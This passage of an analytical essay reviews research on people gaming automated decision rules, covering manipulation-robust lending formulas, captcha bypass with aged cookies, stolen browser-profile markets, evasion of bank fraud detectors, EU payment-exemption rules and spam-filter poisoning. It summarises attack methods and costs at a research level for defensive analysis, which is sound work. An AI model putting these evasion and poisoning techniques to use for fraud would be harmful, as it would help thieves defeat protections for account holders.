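When participants could see the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's (p = 0.021). Showing people the ordinary formula increased its error by 23%, whereas moving from a hidden ordinary rule to a published robust one would increase error by only 9%. Without manipulation, the robust rule would have been about 2% less accurate than the ordinary one.

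The results for income alone are much weaker. The robust rule's error was 19 cents lower when participants saw the formula, but with fewer than 100 observations for each rule, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

The pooled result probably overstates the benefit in a typical case. In the online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain that they chose traits partly because the two rules for them differed enough to compare. This selection favoured traits for which the ordinary rule was easy to manipulate.

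Phone use was also a weak signal, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. Even without manipulation, paying everyone the same amount would have increased the error for those two traits by little more than 1%. When a signal contains so little information, fairly little manipulation can make using it worse than ignoring it, so a slope of zero is worth considering.

The researchers' model correctly identified the robust rule as safer, but it overestimated the ordinary rule's error. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the ordinary rule when participants saw the formula, but the actual error was $4.64. For the robust rule, it predicted $4.02, and the actual error was $4.13.

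### Simpler alternatives

Companies often deal with manipulation by refitting their rules on new data. In the slope example, this eventually led to the fixed point, but in other cases the rule can keep cycling. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a population whose behaviour was easy to manipulate. The ordinary rule's average squared error was 0.25 on the original data and 4,198 once people responded. Refitting the rule cut the error to 1,491, but refitting it again raised it to 4,215, and the rule was still swinging back and forth after 1,000 rounds. The robust rule's error was 6.9. They chose the numbers to make manipulation matter a lot, so the size of the gap is not typical.

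They also simulated refitting with the costs they had measured in Kenya. After about four rounds, the refitted rule did nearly as well as the robust one, but then began to get worse. For intelligence, it ended up less accurate than the original rule.

Another option is to drop the signals that are easiest to manipulate. This makes a rule harder to game but discards useful information. In the Kenyan data, for instance, battery level was one of the best predictors and also one of the easier ones to change. In the simulations, weighting such signals appropriately worked better than excluding them.

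A decision maker who cannot run an experiment might ask people how costly each signal is to change. The researchers surveyed 171 people, including academics and Busara staff, and found a correlation of only 0.30 between their answers and the measured costs. In the experiment, the number of calls made was about 14 times as costly to change as the number of texts sent, but the survey answers implied a ratio of only 1.4. Using the survey answers would still have achieved most of the predicted improvement for income, but none for intelligence.

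### One attacker instead of many borrowers

These studies evaluate a rule by its average error over many people. That makes more sense for a lender that can make up for a few bad loans with many good ones than for an airport, where a single mistake could be a disaster. Even lenders may have to worry about individuals. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out a phone-based lender's rule, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

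The slope example shows that such a person may barely change the average error. Suppose the true trait is trustworthiness and a higher decision means a lighter check. Add to a population of a million one attacker whose ability to manipulate is 50, when hardly anyone else's exceeds 4. At a slope of 0.59, he adds only 0.0003 to the average squared error, so the best slope is still 0.59. Yet manipulation raises his own rating by 50*b*², or about 17 points, on a scale where most people's true traits lie between −2 and 2.

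A flatter rule does help against him, since manipulation would gain him 23 points at the fixed point, compared with 50 at a slope of 1. But to limit his gain to one point, the defender would have to reduce the slope to 0.14, which would raise the average error for everyone else from 0.29 to 0.74.

Keeping the slope at 0.59 and capping the decision at 2 would sacrifice less accuracy than changing the slope. Nobody could then get a lighter check than that, however trustworthy they seem. If both traits follow a bell curve, the cap would affect fewer than one ordinary person in 500. It would also limit the attacker's benefit to 2. The cap is a floor in the sense used earlier. Frankel and Kartik consider only straight-line rules, so their result does not cover it.

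The example also assumes that trustworthy and untrustworthy people are equally good at manipulation. In security, the people who work hardest to look harmless are often the ones the defender most wants to catch. If the correlation between trustworthiness and the ability to manipulate is −0.5 instead of 0, the best slope falls only from 0.59 to 0.56, so reducing the weight on the signal is still right. But the lowest achievable error rises from 0.29 to 0.43.

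Measuring how easily attackers can manipulate a signal is harder still, because a defender cannot recruit a random sample of attackers and pay them to try. Estimates from ordinary people can be badly misleading. In the Kenyan estimates, one of the hardest behaviours to change was the share of time a participant spent within half a kilometre of the Busara office. That probably means hardly anyone would rearrange a week for a few dollars, but someone with more at stake could leave the phone with a friend who worked nearby.

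Market prices may be a better guide to what a determined attacker would have to spend. Björkegren and colleagues noted in the 2023 version of their study that online sellers charged $6 for 1,000 Instagram likes and $25 for 1,000 retweets, which suggests that retweets cost more to fake. Stolen browser profiles also have market prices.

Attackers' costs may also differ from those assumed by the formula used in Kenya. It assumes that each extra text costs more than the last, so people manipulate a little less whenever the reward falls a little. An attacker who writes a program to send texts incurs most of the cost at the start, and can then send thousands for almost nothing. Reducing the reward has no effect on him until the reward no longer covers the cost of the program. The earlier test then applies, which is whether the total reward exceeds the total cost of manipulation.

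The need for commitment does apply to security, and may be greater there. A defender who refits a rule to past data would learn almost nothing from a single attacker in a million records, and nothing from an attacker who has not yet attacked. Nearly everyone the cap affects would be harmless, so each review of the data would seem to show that the defender could safely remove the cap.

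## Bot and login checks that trust a familiar-looking browser

Websites that offer free accounts or sell tickets need to keep out bots, programs that can fill in forms far faster than people. Many use a captcha, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for computers, but these puzzles annoy real customers. In *Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study* (2025), Searles, Prapty and Tsudik tested Google's captcha on a university's account pages for 13 months with more than 3,600 users. In a follow-up survey, 40% of participants called the picture puzzles annoying, while fewer than 10% said the same of a version that only asked them to tick a box.

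### How reCAPTCHA chose a challenge

Google introduced the tick box in 2014 with reCAPTCHA v2. When a visitor ticked it, the browser sent Google details about itself, along with any Google tracking cookie, a small file that lets Google recognise the same browser later. Google used these signals to compute a confidence score, which was higher when the estimated risk was lower. Visitors with high scores only had to tick the box. Those with lower scores also had to pick out matching pictures, and some with the lowest scores had to read distorted text.

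Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis, in *I Am Robot* (2016), tested which signals raised the score. A nine-day-old tracking cookie was enough to get the tick box, even if nobody had browsed with it. The country, the amount of browsing and a week of wrong answers to puzzles made no difference. Using a new Google account put the attacker at a disadvantage, because the account had to be 60 days old before Google offered the tick box.

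The researchers created more than 63,000 cookies in a day on one machine, limited only by the machine's speed. The nine-day wait would delay an attacker's first attack but not later ones, since the attacker could start a new batch every day. With aged cookies, the researchers passed 52,000 to 60,000 tick-box challenges a day from a single internet address. Solved captchas sold for about $2 per 1,000 at the time, so a day's output was worth more than $100.

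Each cookie was good for up to eight easy challenges a day, so one day's batch could have supplied about 500,000. The attack was limited by request rate rather than by cookies, because Google temporarily blocked the IP address when requests came too fast, however trustworthy the cookies looked. The block set a minimum level of protection, but a low one, because an attacker could spread the requests over more addresses.

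The strict check was also weak, as the researchers' program solved 71% of the picture puzzles, taking about 19 seconds on each. At that rate, one copy of the program would pass about 3,200 puzzles a day, so using aged cookies was about 16 times faster. An attacker could run more copies, but each would need computing power, while ticking a box needs almost none.

Before Google began to trust old cookies, bots had no reason to keep them, so an old cookie may well have been good evidence of a human visitor. But no earlier attack had needed cookies in bulk, so nobody had made them hard to produce. Google was in much the same position as a lender that sets a rule using data from before borrowers knew about the rule.

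Sivakorn and colleagues suggested limiting how many cookies one machine could create and making trust grow with the amount of browsing. After they reported their findings, Google changed its risk analysis to counter the attack and made the picture puzzles stricter, so the researchers' figures describe an old version of the system.

### Bot checks since then

Eight years later, reCAPTCHA v2 still relied heavily on cookies and browsing history. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) counted how many puzzles their bot had to solve before Google let it through. It needed 8.4 on average and at most 58 with an empty browser, but only 2.7 on average and at most eight with a real user's cookies and history. The second browser was also logged in to a Google account, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the account from that of the cookies.

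The bot eventually got through every time in the main tests. A human tester under the same conditions needed 3.5 puzzles on average, slightly more than the bot, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). If the strict check stops hardly any bots, an attacker who improves the confidence score mainly gains speed.

Searles and colleagues conclude that reCAPTCHA v2 offers "practically no security" and that websites should stop using it. That seems a little too strong, because bot operators still need image-recognition software and a plausible browser, which probably keeps out the least capable operators. But the puzzles no longer seem to distinguish people from machines.

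By 2026, Google was moving away from puzzles. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes a service that checks most visitors in the background. Website owners can write rules that use risk scores and the identity of AI agents acting for customers. Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* (2026) add IP addresses and browser descriptions to the signals that can trigger a challenge. Amazon's cloud business also lets sites set rules for when to show a captcha, according to InfoQ (2026).

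Google's new strict check, still in preview in July 2026, shows a QR code to establish that a human is present. Zhen writes that Google designed it to make automated fraud unprofitable. The check also produces a new kind of false alarm because it requires Google Play Services, which some privacy-focused Android phones lack (Hashim, 2026, *Google's New reCAPTCHA QR System Locks Out Privacy-Focused Android Users*).

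If the QR code stops bots, attackers gain more by making their browsers look trustworthy, as they do whenever a strict check improves. Google reports that the service reduces account takeovers by 51% on average but does not explain in the announcement how it measured this.

### Logins from unfamiliar devices

Websites use the same design to protect existing accounts from people with stolen passwords. In *risk-based login*, the site compares the device and location with those of the user's earlier logins. If they look familiar, the password is enough; otherwise the site asks for a second proof, such as a code sent by email. Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2020) note in *Is This Really You?* that NIST recommends the method and several large services use it. Banks score payments in a similar way.

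Asking everyone for a second proof of identity would be safer, but few people choose it. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) cites figures showing that only about 4% of Facebook users had turned it on in 2021.

Their study uses a risk formula that large services such as Google and Amazon probably use in some form. For each feature of a login, such as the city or the browser, the site calculates

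risk factor = share of all users' logins with this value ÷ share of this user's logins with this value.

Suppose a woman makes 90% of her logins from Oslo and 10% from Bergen, and each city accounts for 20% of all logins to the site. The factor for each city is its share of all logins divided by its share of hers, which is 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.22 for Oslo and 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2 for Bergen, so a login from Bergen looks nine times as risky. The site multiplies the factors for all the features, then adjusts for how often the user logs in.

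The top half of the fraction represents the attacker as, in effect, a random user of the site. This is reasonable for an attacker trying thousands of leaked passwords, but one who copies the victim's browser and location gets the same low risk estimate as the victim.

### What a stolen profile costs

Criminals can buy what they need to imitate a victim's browser. In *Impersonation-as-a-Service*, Campobasso and Allodi (2020) studied an invitation-only Russian market, which they did not name for fear of retaliation. Its operators used malware to collect passwords, cookies and browser details from infected computers. They sold each victim's data as a profile, with software that made the buyer's browser resemble the victim's.

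The market offered about 262,000 profiles for between $0.70 and $96 each, and half cost $5 or less. These prices directly measure the cost of manipulation, which researchers in Kenya had to estimate for phone behaviour through a field experiment. If a $5 profile raises an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 60%, it is worth buying for any account that would yield more than $10. Attackers' technical skill also matters less, because the seller does the difficult part.

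However, the price includes much more than the disguise. Campobasso and Allodi estimated how much each feature added to the price of a profile, holding the others constant:

| Feature of the profile | Added to the price |
|---|---|
| Access to a cryptocurrency account | $10.12 |
| Access to a bank or payment account | $6.20 |
| Access to a shopping account | $3.22 |
| Access to a service such as email or streaming | $2.31 |
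| Access to a social media account | $1.68 |
| Each browser fingerprint taken directly from the victim's device | $1.11 |
| Each additional stolen login or similar record | $0.10 |

A browser fingerprint is a set of details, such as the installed fonts, that helps a site recognise a particular browser. Only about 4% of the profiles for sale included a fingerprint from the victim's device, but the market's software could often construct one for the rest from other stolen data. Buyers were therefore paying mostly for the access a profile gave them, and a fingerprint from the victim's device added only about a dollar to the price.

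Besides paying for a profile, an attacker has to get into the market, turn access into money and risk arrest. The researchers did not buy any profiles, for ethical reasons, so they could not test how often the profiles got past the checks.

Asking prices don't show what people will pay, so Campobasso and Allodi returned to the market and tracked its sales over 161 days in 2021. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023) estimates that the market sold up to about 700 profiles a day and took in an average of $3,000 to $4,000 a day. Over the whole period, it advertised about 98,000 profiles and sold between 20,000 and 28,000.

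Most profiles went unsold, which suggests that they were not in short supply. Price explained only about 3% of the variation in which profiles sold, so raising prices by a few dollars would probably not deter many buyers. Buyers cared more about where the victim lived. North American profiles made up 12% of those on offer but 35% of sales. Buyers also wanted fresh data. The chance of a sale fell sharply after the first day and was negligible after the sixth, perhaps because buyers expected old cookies to stop working.

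Authorities closed one large market of this kind, Genesis Market, in April 2023. It had sold stolen logins from infected computers since 2018 and was advertising data from about 460,000 devices when it was shut down, according to Eurojust's *Online market selling stolen account credentials to criminals worldwide taken down* (2023). Over its lifetime, it had offered access to more than 1.5 million computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Genesis Market Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Europol's *Takedown of notorious hacker marketplace selling your identity to criminals* (2023) reports 119 arrests.

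The trade has continued since Genesis closed. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, three Google employees, write in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) that criminals still use stolen cookies to bundle and sell access to accounts. Closing a market may make profiles more expensive for a while, but websites still rely on signals that malware can copy.

### What risk-based login still stops

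Most attackers make little effort to imitate the victim's usual login. Wiefling and colleagues analysed 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users of the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor. Of the attacks they identified, 97% came from outside the victim's country. This figure may overstate the share of crude attacks, because they identified attacks by matching internet addresses to a list of known attackers.

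They then calculated how often the site would have to ask legitimate users for a second proof to catch a given share of attackers. All the attackers in the table have the right password, and the last column is for a typical user with 12 earlier logins.

| Attacker | Share caught | How often a legitimate user needs a second proof |
|---|---|---|
| Random location and browser, or common attack setups | 99% | Every 6th login |
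| Victim's country and a popular browser | 99% | Every 4th login |
| Location, device and browser the victim is likely to use | 99% | Every 4th login |
| Real account takeovers | 78% | Every 6th login |
| Real account takeovers | 90% | Every login |

The first three rows support the defenders' case, showing that risk-based login can stop nearly all simple attacks while sparing legitimate users most of the extra checks. Catching 90% of the crudest attackers would never require a second proof from the typical user. People who log in rarely benefit less, because their devices and addresses are more likely to have changed between visits. To catch 99% of the attackers in the second and third rows, the site would have to ask people who log in weekly or less often for a second proof almost every time.

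The first three rows come from simulated attackers, while the last two come from 87 takeovers that Telenor's security team discovered. Catching 90% of those takeovers would mean asking for a second proof at every login, so the risk estimate would no longer save any effort. Even the 78% figure may be too high for attackers using stolen profiles, because the security team is less likely to have noticed attackers who imitated their victims well, and the data don't show how many of the 87 had copied the victim's browser.

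### Signals that are harder to copy

Sites can instead use signals that cost more to fake. An attacker can make a connection appear to come from another country by routing it through a server there. Wiefling and colleagues found that a site can check the claimed location by measuring how long messages take to travel to the user's device and back. To fake this, an attacker needs access to a device in the right area, which is more expensive than an ordinary relay but still obtainable.

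After someone logs in, a website normally gives the browser a session cookie so that it doesn't have to ask for the password on every page. A thief who copies this cookie can use the account without logging in. Google's Device Bound Session Credentials tie the session to one computer. A security chip in the computer creates a secret key that cannot leave the chip. The website issues short-lived cookies, and the browser can renew them only by proving that it has access to the key, so a copied cookie soon stops working.

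Once malware has copied a cookie, a criminal can sell it to anyone, but a buyer who also needs the key has to act through the victim's computer for as long as the attack lasts. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" among protected sessions, without giving a figure. In May 2026, Google turned the protection on by default for users of its Workspace office software in Chrome on Windows (Google, *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials*, 2026).

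The protection begins only after login. Someone with a stolen password can start a new session on another computer, and that computer's chip will create a valid key. The website still has to recognise that login as suspicious from the same signals that an attacker can imitate with a stolen profile. Ackerman and colleagues write that Google is working on a way to tie new sessions to a key that the website already trusts, which would help close this gap.

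Websites also have to add support for the system, and some devices have no suitable chip. For those devices, Google is considering storing keys in software. These keys would probably be easier to steal, since Ackerman and colleagues write that software alone cannot reliably stop malware from copying cookies.

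## Bank fraud detection and low-risk payments

A thief who has taken over someone's bank account, perhaps with a stolen password and browser profile, still has to transfer the money out, and banks compare transfers with the account holder's habits.

### How a bank scores a transfer

A bank receives only a few facts about each transfer, mainly the amount, the time, the receiving account and the connection it came from. It combines them with the customer's earlier transfers to compute many more signals, such as how much she has sent in the past hour, day, week and month, how far this amount is from her average, and whether she has paid this account before. A fraud detector turns these signals into a risk score. Transfers with low scores go through without inspection, and staff inspect the others.

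Suppose a customer's transfers average €400 and she rarely sends more than €2,000 in a week. A thief who sends €10,000 at once stands out. He could send 25 transfers of €400 instead, but making them all in one day would also look unusual. If he sends no more than €2,000 a week, stealing €10,000 takes at least five weeks, and the customer may read her bank statement before then. To avoid detection, he has to leave money in the account and spend more time on the theft.

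A fraudster can hardly imitate the customer's usual choice of payees, because he has to send the money to an account that he or an accomplice controls, and the customer has almost certainly never paid that account.

### What imitation costs the thief

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues studied how thieves could evade fraud detectors. They used about 549,000 real transfers from 2012–13 and about 471,000 from 2014–15, all from one banking group. Bank staff had removed any fraud, so the researchers added artificial frauds modelled on real schemes. They trained six detectors on the newer data, including Banksealer, which the bank was using. Each detector flagged the riskiest 1% of transfers, about as many as staff could inspect, so a thief could avoid detection by keeping fraudulent transfers out of that 1%.

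The simulated thief controlled his victims' accounts and could usually see a month of their past transfers. He used his own detector as a stand-in for the bank's and made only the transfers it rated as legitimate. He was tested at four levels of knowledge: he knew nothing about the bank's detector and trained the stand-in on the older data, he had the bank's own training data, he knew which signals the bank computes, or he knew everything. At each level, he tried three plans: 20 transfers of €2,500 from each victim, 10 of €10,000, and five of €15,000. The table averages the results over the three plans.

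| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Disguised frauds missed, thief knows nothing | Same, thief has the training data | Same, thief knows the signals | Planned thefts that a fully informed thief could make unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 62% | 58% | 61% | 34% |
| Active learning | 10% | 70% | 63% | 77% | 30% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 84% | 79% | 83% | 63% |
| Neural network | 13% | 87% | 88% | 89% | 72% |
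| Logistic regression | 54% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Banksealer | 89% | 84% | 84% | not tested | 47% |

Carminati and colleagues summarise the evasion rate as 60% to 100%, though it was as low as 45% in one test. Partial knowledge hardly helped the thief, so keeping the training data or the list of signals secret would have done little to protect the bank.

The first column shows how much of this was due to the disguise. The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, missed 4% of ordinary frauds and about 60% of disguised ones. Banksealer missed most frauds whether or not the thief disguised them. The researchers had kept the bank analysts' settings, which mainly treated foreign transfers as suspicious.

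A thief with full knowledge could test every theft in advance, so the bank never flagged one, but he had to give up many of the thefts he had planned. Against the random forest, the third plan would have brought him €24 million from 320 victims, and he got €7.7 million. A thief who knew nothing got slightly more, €8.1 million, but the bank flagged at least one theft from 68% of his victims. In the other two plans, full knowledge roughly doubled the thief's takings compared with knowing nothing.

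Making smaller transfers did not always help the thief avoid detection. When the thief knew nothing, the random forest caught at least one theft from 93% of victims under the plan with 20 small transfers, compared with 68% under the plan with five large ones. Each extra transfer gives the bank another chance to detect the theft. Unlike a bot operator, who can discard a cookie that stops working, a thief may lose access to the account after one mistake.

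The thief also needs a large set of bank transfers to train the stand-in, data that is hard to get. Both datasets came from the same bank, so the thief's stand-in was probably more accurate than one trained on another bank's customers would be.

### A thief who learns from refusals

Many card thieves have only the card details and cannot see what the owner usually buys. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) models such a thief, who has many stolen cards but no customer history or training data. He sees whether each payment goes through, and a program uses these results to improve his choices by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning.

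On a dataset of 250,000 real card payments by Europeans, the program got 86–88% of its first 300 payments past a neural network, and 93–96% of its first 4,000. A random forest blocked more payments, particularly when the thief could control few of the signals. In the setting hardest for the thief, 46% of the first 300 payments and 64% of the first 4,000 got past the random forest.

Simulated card payments showed more clearly which signals matter, because the researchers knew what each one meant. When the thief controlled every signal, his success rate against the random forest was 15% over 300 payments and 75% over 4,000. When he could not control the signals based on the card's and the shop's history, his success rates were 24% and 28%, so he learned almost nothing. The same restriction did not help against the neural network, where 97% of the 4,000 payments got through, because a signal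 that is hard to fake protects the bank only if the detector gives it enough weight.

These success rates count a €1 payment as much as a €1,000 one, so they do not show how much money the thief would make. They also leave out the cards he could lose while learning. A 75% success rate over 4,000 payments means 1,000 refusals, and he could lose a card each time. The detector stayed the same throughout, and half of the payments in its training data were frauds, a far higher share than a bank would see.

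Real thieves may be less careful. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that most fraudsters ignore the cardholder's habits when they first use a stolen card.

### When missed frauds become training data

Banks retrain their detectors regularly because customers' habits change. The new training data include recent transfers, which the bank labels fraudulent if it caught them and legitimate otherwise. A theft that the detector misses therefore becomes an example of normal behaviour. This is a form of poisoning, though the thief never edits the training data directly. The theft also enters the customer's history, so a second payment to the same account no longer counts as a payment to a new recipient.

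*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated two months of fraud with data from an Italian bank. The thief began by imitating the habits of 30 victims, then stole larger amounts as his thefts succeeded. The bank retrained its detector every week or every two weeks, and blocked the thief from a customer's account after flagging a single theft there.

How much he stole depended on the detector and on how quickly he raised the amounts:

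- With no knowledge of the detector, he took between €42,000 and €350,000.
- Knowing its signals and retraining schedule, he took between €51,000 and €388,000.
- With full knowledge, he took between €213,000 and €1,029,000.

Without full knowledge, he eventually triggered an alarm on 53–91% of the accounts, but often only after he had taken money from them.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to poisoning. The researchers did not compare their results with a detector that never retrained, and the thief had planned to raise the amounts anyway. Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks made little difference in most tests.

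They also tested a countermeasure. They took real, legitimate transfers, kept the amount and time, and changed details such as the receiving account and the connection. If the detector missed one of these imitation thefts, they added it to the training data, labeled as fraud. This should teach the detector to rely less on the amount and time, which a thief can copy, and more on signals that are hard to copy. The robust rule in the Kenyan experiment did mostly the same thing by giving less weight to text messages.

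The table shows average losses to the thief before and after the countermeasure, with retraining every two weeks.

| Detector | Thief knows nothing: before | After | Thief knows everything: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €55,000 | €4,000 | €294,000 | €89,000 |
| Active learning | €53,000 | €49,000 | €274,000 | €207,000 |
| XGBoost | €187,000 | €1,000 | €424,000 | €102,000 |
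| Neural network | €267,000 | €114,000 | €502,000 | €326,000 |
| Logistic regression | €256,000 | €63,000 | €673,000 | €295,000 |
| Support vector machine | €291,000 | €25,000 | €920,000 | €247,000 |

In some tests, the countermeasure cut losses by 100%. With XGBoost as the detector, for example, a thief who knew its signals and retraining schedule stole nothing. Against a fully informed thief, the average reduction was between 24% and 76%, and the active-learning detector sometimes did worse with the countermeasure than without it. The countermeasure worked mainly by catching the first theft. Once a theft had got through, the detector was worse at recognising later ones.

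It also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. A bank that wrongly flagged 50,000 of a million legitimate transfers before would flag about 57,000 to 91,000 afterwards.

In the simulation, the bank never learns about a theft its detector missed. In reality, many customers notice that money is gone and complain. If a complaint arrives before the bank next retrains the detector, the bank can correct the label in time. A thief can imitate a customer's spending, but he has much less influence over whether the customer notices the theft.

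### Payments that skip strong authentication

European payment law uses reported fraud more formally. It normally requires *strong customer authentication* for electronic payments, meaning customers must prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. Because this slows purchases, the law allows exceptions. One lets a payment firm skip the check for an online payment that its own analysis rates as low-risk. The firm must look for warning signs such as unusual spending, an abnormal location or a known pattern of fraud.

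The largest payment that a firm may exempt depends on its recent fraud rate, the share of money that goes to fraudsters. Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which contains the detailed rules, sets these limits:

| Payments up to | Highest fraud rate allowed, online card payments | Highest fraud rate allowed, online credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

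The firm calculates the rate over 90 days, including payments that it authenticated. If the rate is above a limit for two quarters in a row, the firm must stop using the exemption for that range of payments. It may start again after one quarter at or below the limit.

Suppose a firm handles €1 billion of online card payments each quarter and loses €500,000 of it to fraud. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it may exempt low-risk payments of up to €250. If fraud rises to €800,000 and stays there for two quarters, the rate is 0.08%, and the firm may exempt payments only up to €100.

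According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, firms used the low-risk exemption for 29% of the online card payments that they did not strongly authenticate in 2024. The fraud rate for these exempted payments was 0.09% in the first half of the year and 0.08% in the second, close to the 0.091% for all online card payments. Firms rarely used the exemption for credit transfers. In the second half of 2024, the fraud rate for exempted transfers was 0.003%, compared with about 0.001% for all credit transfers.

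### Why the fraud rates are hard to compare

In Europe, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. For credit transfers, the fraud rate was higher with strong authentication. If authentication caused these differences, it would be reducing fraud on card payments but increasing it on transfers.

A more likely explanation is that the two groups contain different kinds of payment. Firms tend to authenticate transfers that are large or look risky. Many of the transfers they exempt are between a customer's own accounts or go through secure company systems, where a thief has little to gain. Similarly, the unauthenticated card payments include both contactless payments in shops, which have very little fraud, and online purchases, which have much more.

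Fraudsters can also persuade customers to make the payment themselves, for example by pretending to be the bank. The customer then passes the authentication check because she is the account holder. Such manipulation accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. The EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed to stop, but that countering manipulation of customers will require other measures.

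The EBA and ECB report that card fraud was about 17 times as common when the other payment firm was outside the European Economic Area as in domestic payments. Strong authentication may not be compulsory outside the area, so this supports the case for it. But authentication cannot explain the whole difference, because even authenticated card payments had much higher fraud rates outside the area than inside it.

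A firm could authenticate a random sample of the payments it rates as low-risk and compare their fraud rate with that of the rest. Because chance would decide which payments get the check, the difference would show more clearly how much fraud the exemption lets through.

### Correction by measured losses

A thief who learns to look like a low-risk customer can get past the score, but the fraud still counts towards the firm's fraud rate once the firm learns of it. If enough thieves succeed, the firm has to authenticate more payments, even if it never finds out how they did it. This correction is possible because payment fraud is common enough to measure and, in most cases, small enough to survive. The airport profile could not be corrected this way, because the authorities could not wait for successful attacks to show that it was failing.

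The limits also act as a commitment, like the lender's in Frankel and Kartik's model. A shop might press its payment firm to exempt more purchases, since every extra step at the checkout can lose a sale. The firm cannot agree if its fraud rate is too high, even if the individual payments look safe. The exemption never applies above €500, whatever the payment's score, so a thief can use it to take at most €500 in a single payment.

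But the correction is slow. A thief can steal a lot in the two quarters before a firm loses its permission, and by then he may have moved on to another firm. A single thief may also steal too little to trigger the correction. If he steals €100,000 from the firm with €1 billion of payments, its fraud rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points. The rule therefore works better against a method that spreads among many thieves than against one thief who keeps it to himself.

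Firms have a more immediate reason to be careful, because they are liable for unauthorised payments that they chose not to authenticate, but this liability covers only some fraud losses. In 2024, customers bore 38% of the losses from card fraud, and more than 87% in some countries. They bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud. Firms' own losses therefore give them the least reason to improve their checks on credit transfers, where most fraud now involves manipulating the customer.

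## Spam filters trained to block legitimate mail

An adversary can gain by making other people's legitimate mail look like spam, as well as by making his own activity look ordinary. For example, a company bidding for a contract might want the customer's spam filter to block rival bids. A spammer might want the filter to block so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off.

A better floor does not help here, because the harm comes from the strict response to a high risk estimate, and a harsher response does more harm. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the owner's time if the filter moves suspicious mail to a folder she reads every evening, but if the filter deletes the mail, she may never see the cheapest bid.

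### How a spam filter learns

SpamBayes, a free filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times by 2008, learns from emails labelled as spam or legitimate. For each word, it calculates

word score = share of spam containing the word ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it).

A word that appears only in legitimate mail scores 0, and one that appears only in spam scores 1. SpamBayes moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, because a few emails are weak evidence. It rates a new email by combining the word scores furthest from neutral, up to 150 of them, into a risk estimate between 0 and 1. By default, SpamBayes treats an email as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9 and as "unsure" in between.

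Spammers more often try to lower the spam score of their own mail. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek estimated that adding 150 words or fewer to each message would get half of the blocked spam past either of two common types of filter. They estimated that 30 words would be enough if the spammer could send test messages first. Frequent retraining helped against this attack, but it also gives attackers an opportunity to poison the training data.

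### Poisoning SpamBayes

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) considers an organisation that regularly retrains SpamBayes on all the mail it receives. An attacker sends the organisation spam full of ordinary words. After training on these emails, SpamBayes rates those words, and any legitimate mail that contains them, as more suspicious.

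The poisoning in the bank simulation worked because the bank had labelled missed thefts as legitimate. Here the attack emails are correctly labelled as spam, so more careful labelling would not help.

Suppose the training data contain 5,000 spam emails and 5,000 legitimate ones. The word "meeting" appears in 500 of the legitimate emails and 20 of the spam, which gives it a spam score of 0.04. If an attacker adds 101 emails containing the word, and the filter is trained on them as spam, the score rises only to 0.19. But the same attack on "scaffolding", which appears in ten legitimate emails and no spam, raises its score from 0 to 0.91 (ignoring the adjustment for rare words). A small number of attack emails can make the filter treat rare words from legitimate mail as signs of spam, and an attacker can include many such words in each email.

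In the experiments, 101 attack emails made up about 1% of the training data. When these emails contained the 90,000 most common words from online discussion groups, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Attack emails that used words from an ordinary English dictionary were less effective because the dictionary lacked slang and common misspellings.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. When the attacker sent 2% of the emails, those emails contained more than six times as many words as all the others combined. Limiting the length of training emails would probably have stopped this version, although Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adapt to such checks.

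In a targeted attack, a bidder tries to block a rival's email by guessing some of the words in it, such as the names of companies and products. In one test, the attacker added 300 emails to a training set of 5,000. When he could guess 30% of the words in the rival's email, SpamBayes no longer rated it as legitimate in 60% of cases. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, 32% of attempts succeeded. These results are rough because each test used only 20 target emails. The targeted attack may be more dangerous in practice than one that blocks a third of a user's mail, which she will notice, because she may not miss a single email she was not expecting.

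### Checking mail before the filter learns from it

Nelson and colleagues tried to remove harmful emails from the training data. For each new email, they trained one small filter on 20 other emails and a second on those 20 plus the new one, then compared the two on 50 more. They repeated this five times and rejected the email if it made the filter much worse. On average, each email from the general attack caused at least 6.8 more errors on legitimate mail, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4. The test caught all of these attack emails and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam emails.

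The test takes a lot of computation because every incoming email requires several extra rounds of training. The gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is also fairly narrow, so an attacker might get under the limit by sending more emails with fewer words in each. The test could not distinguish targeted attack emails from ordinary spam, because the attack emails mainly affect an email that has not arrived yet.

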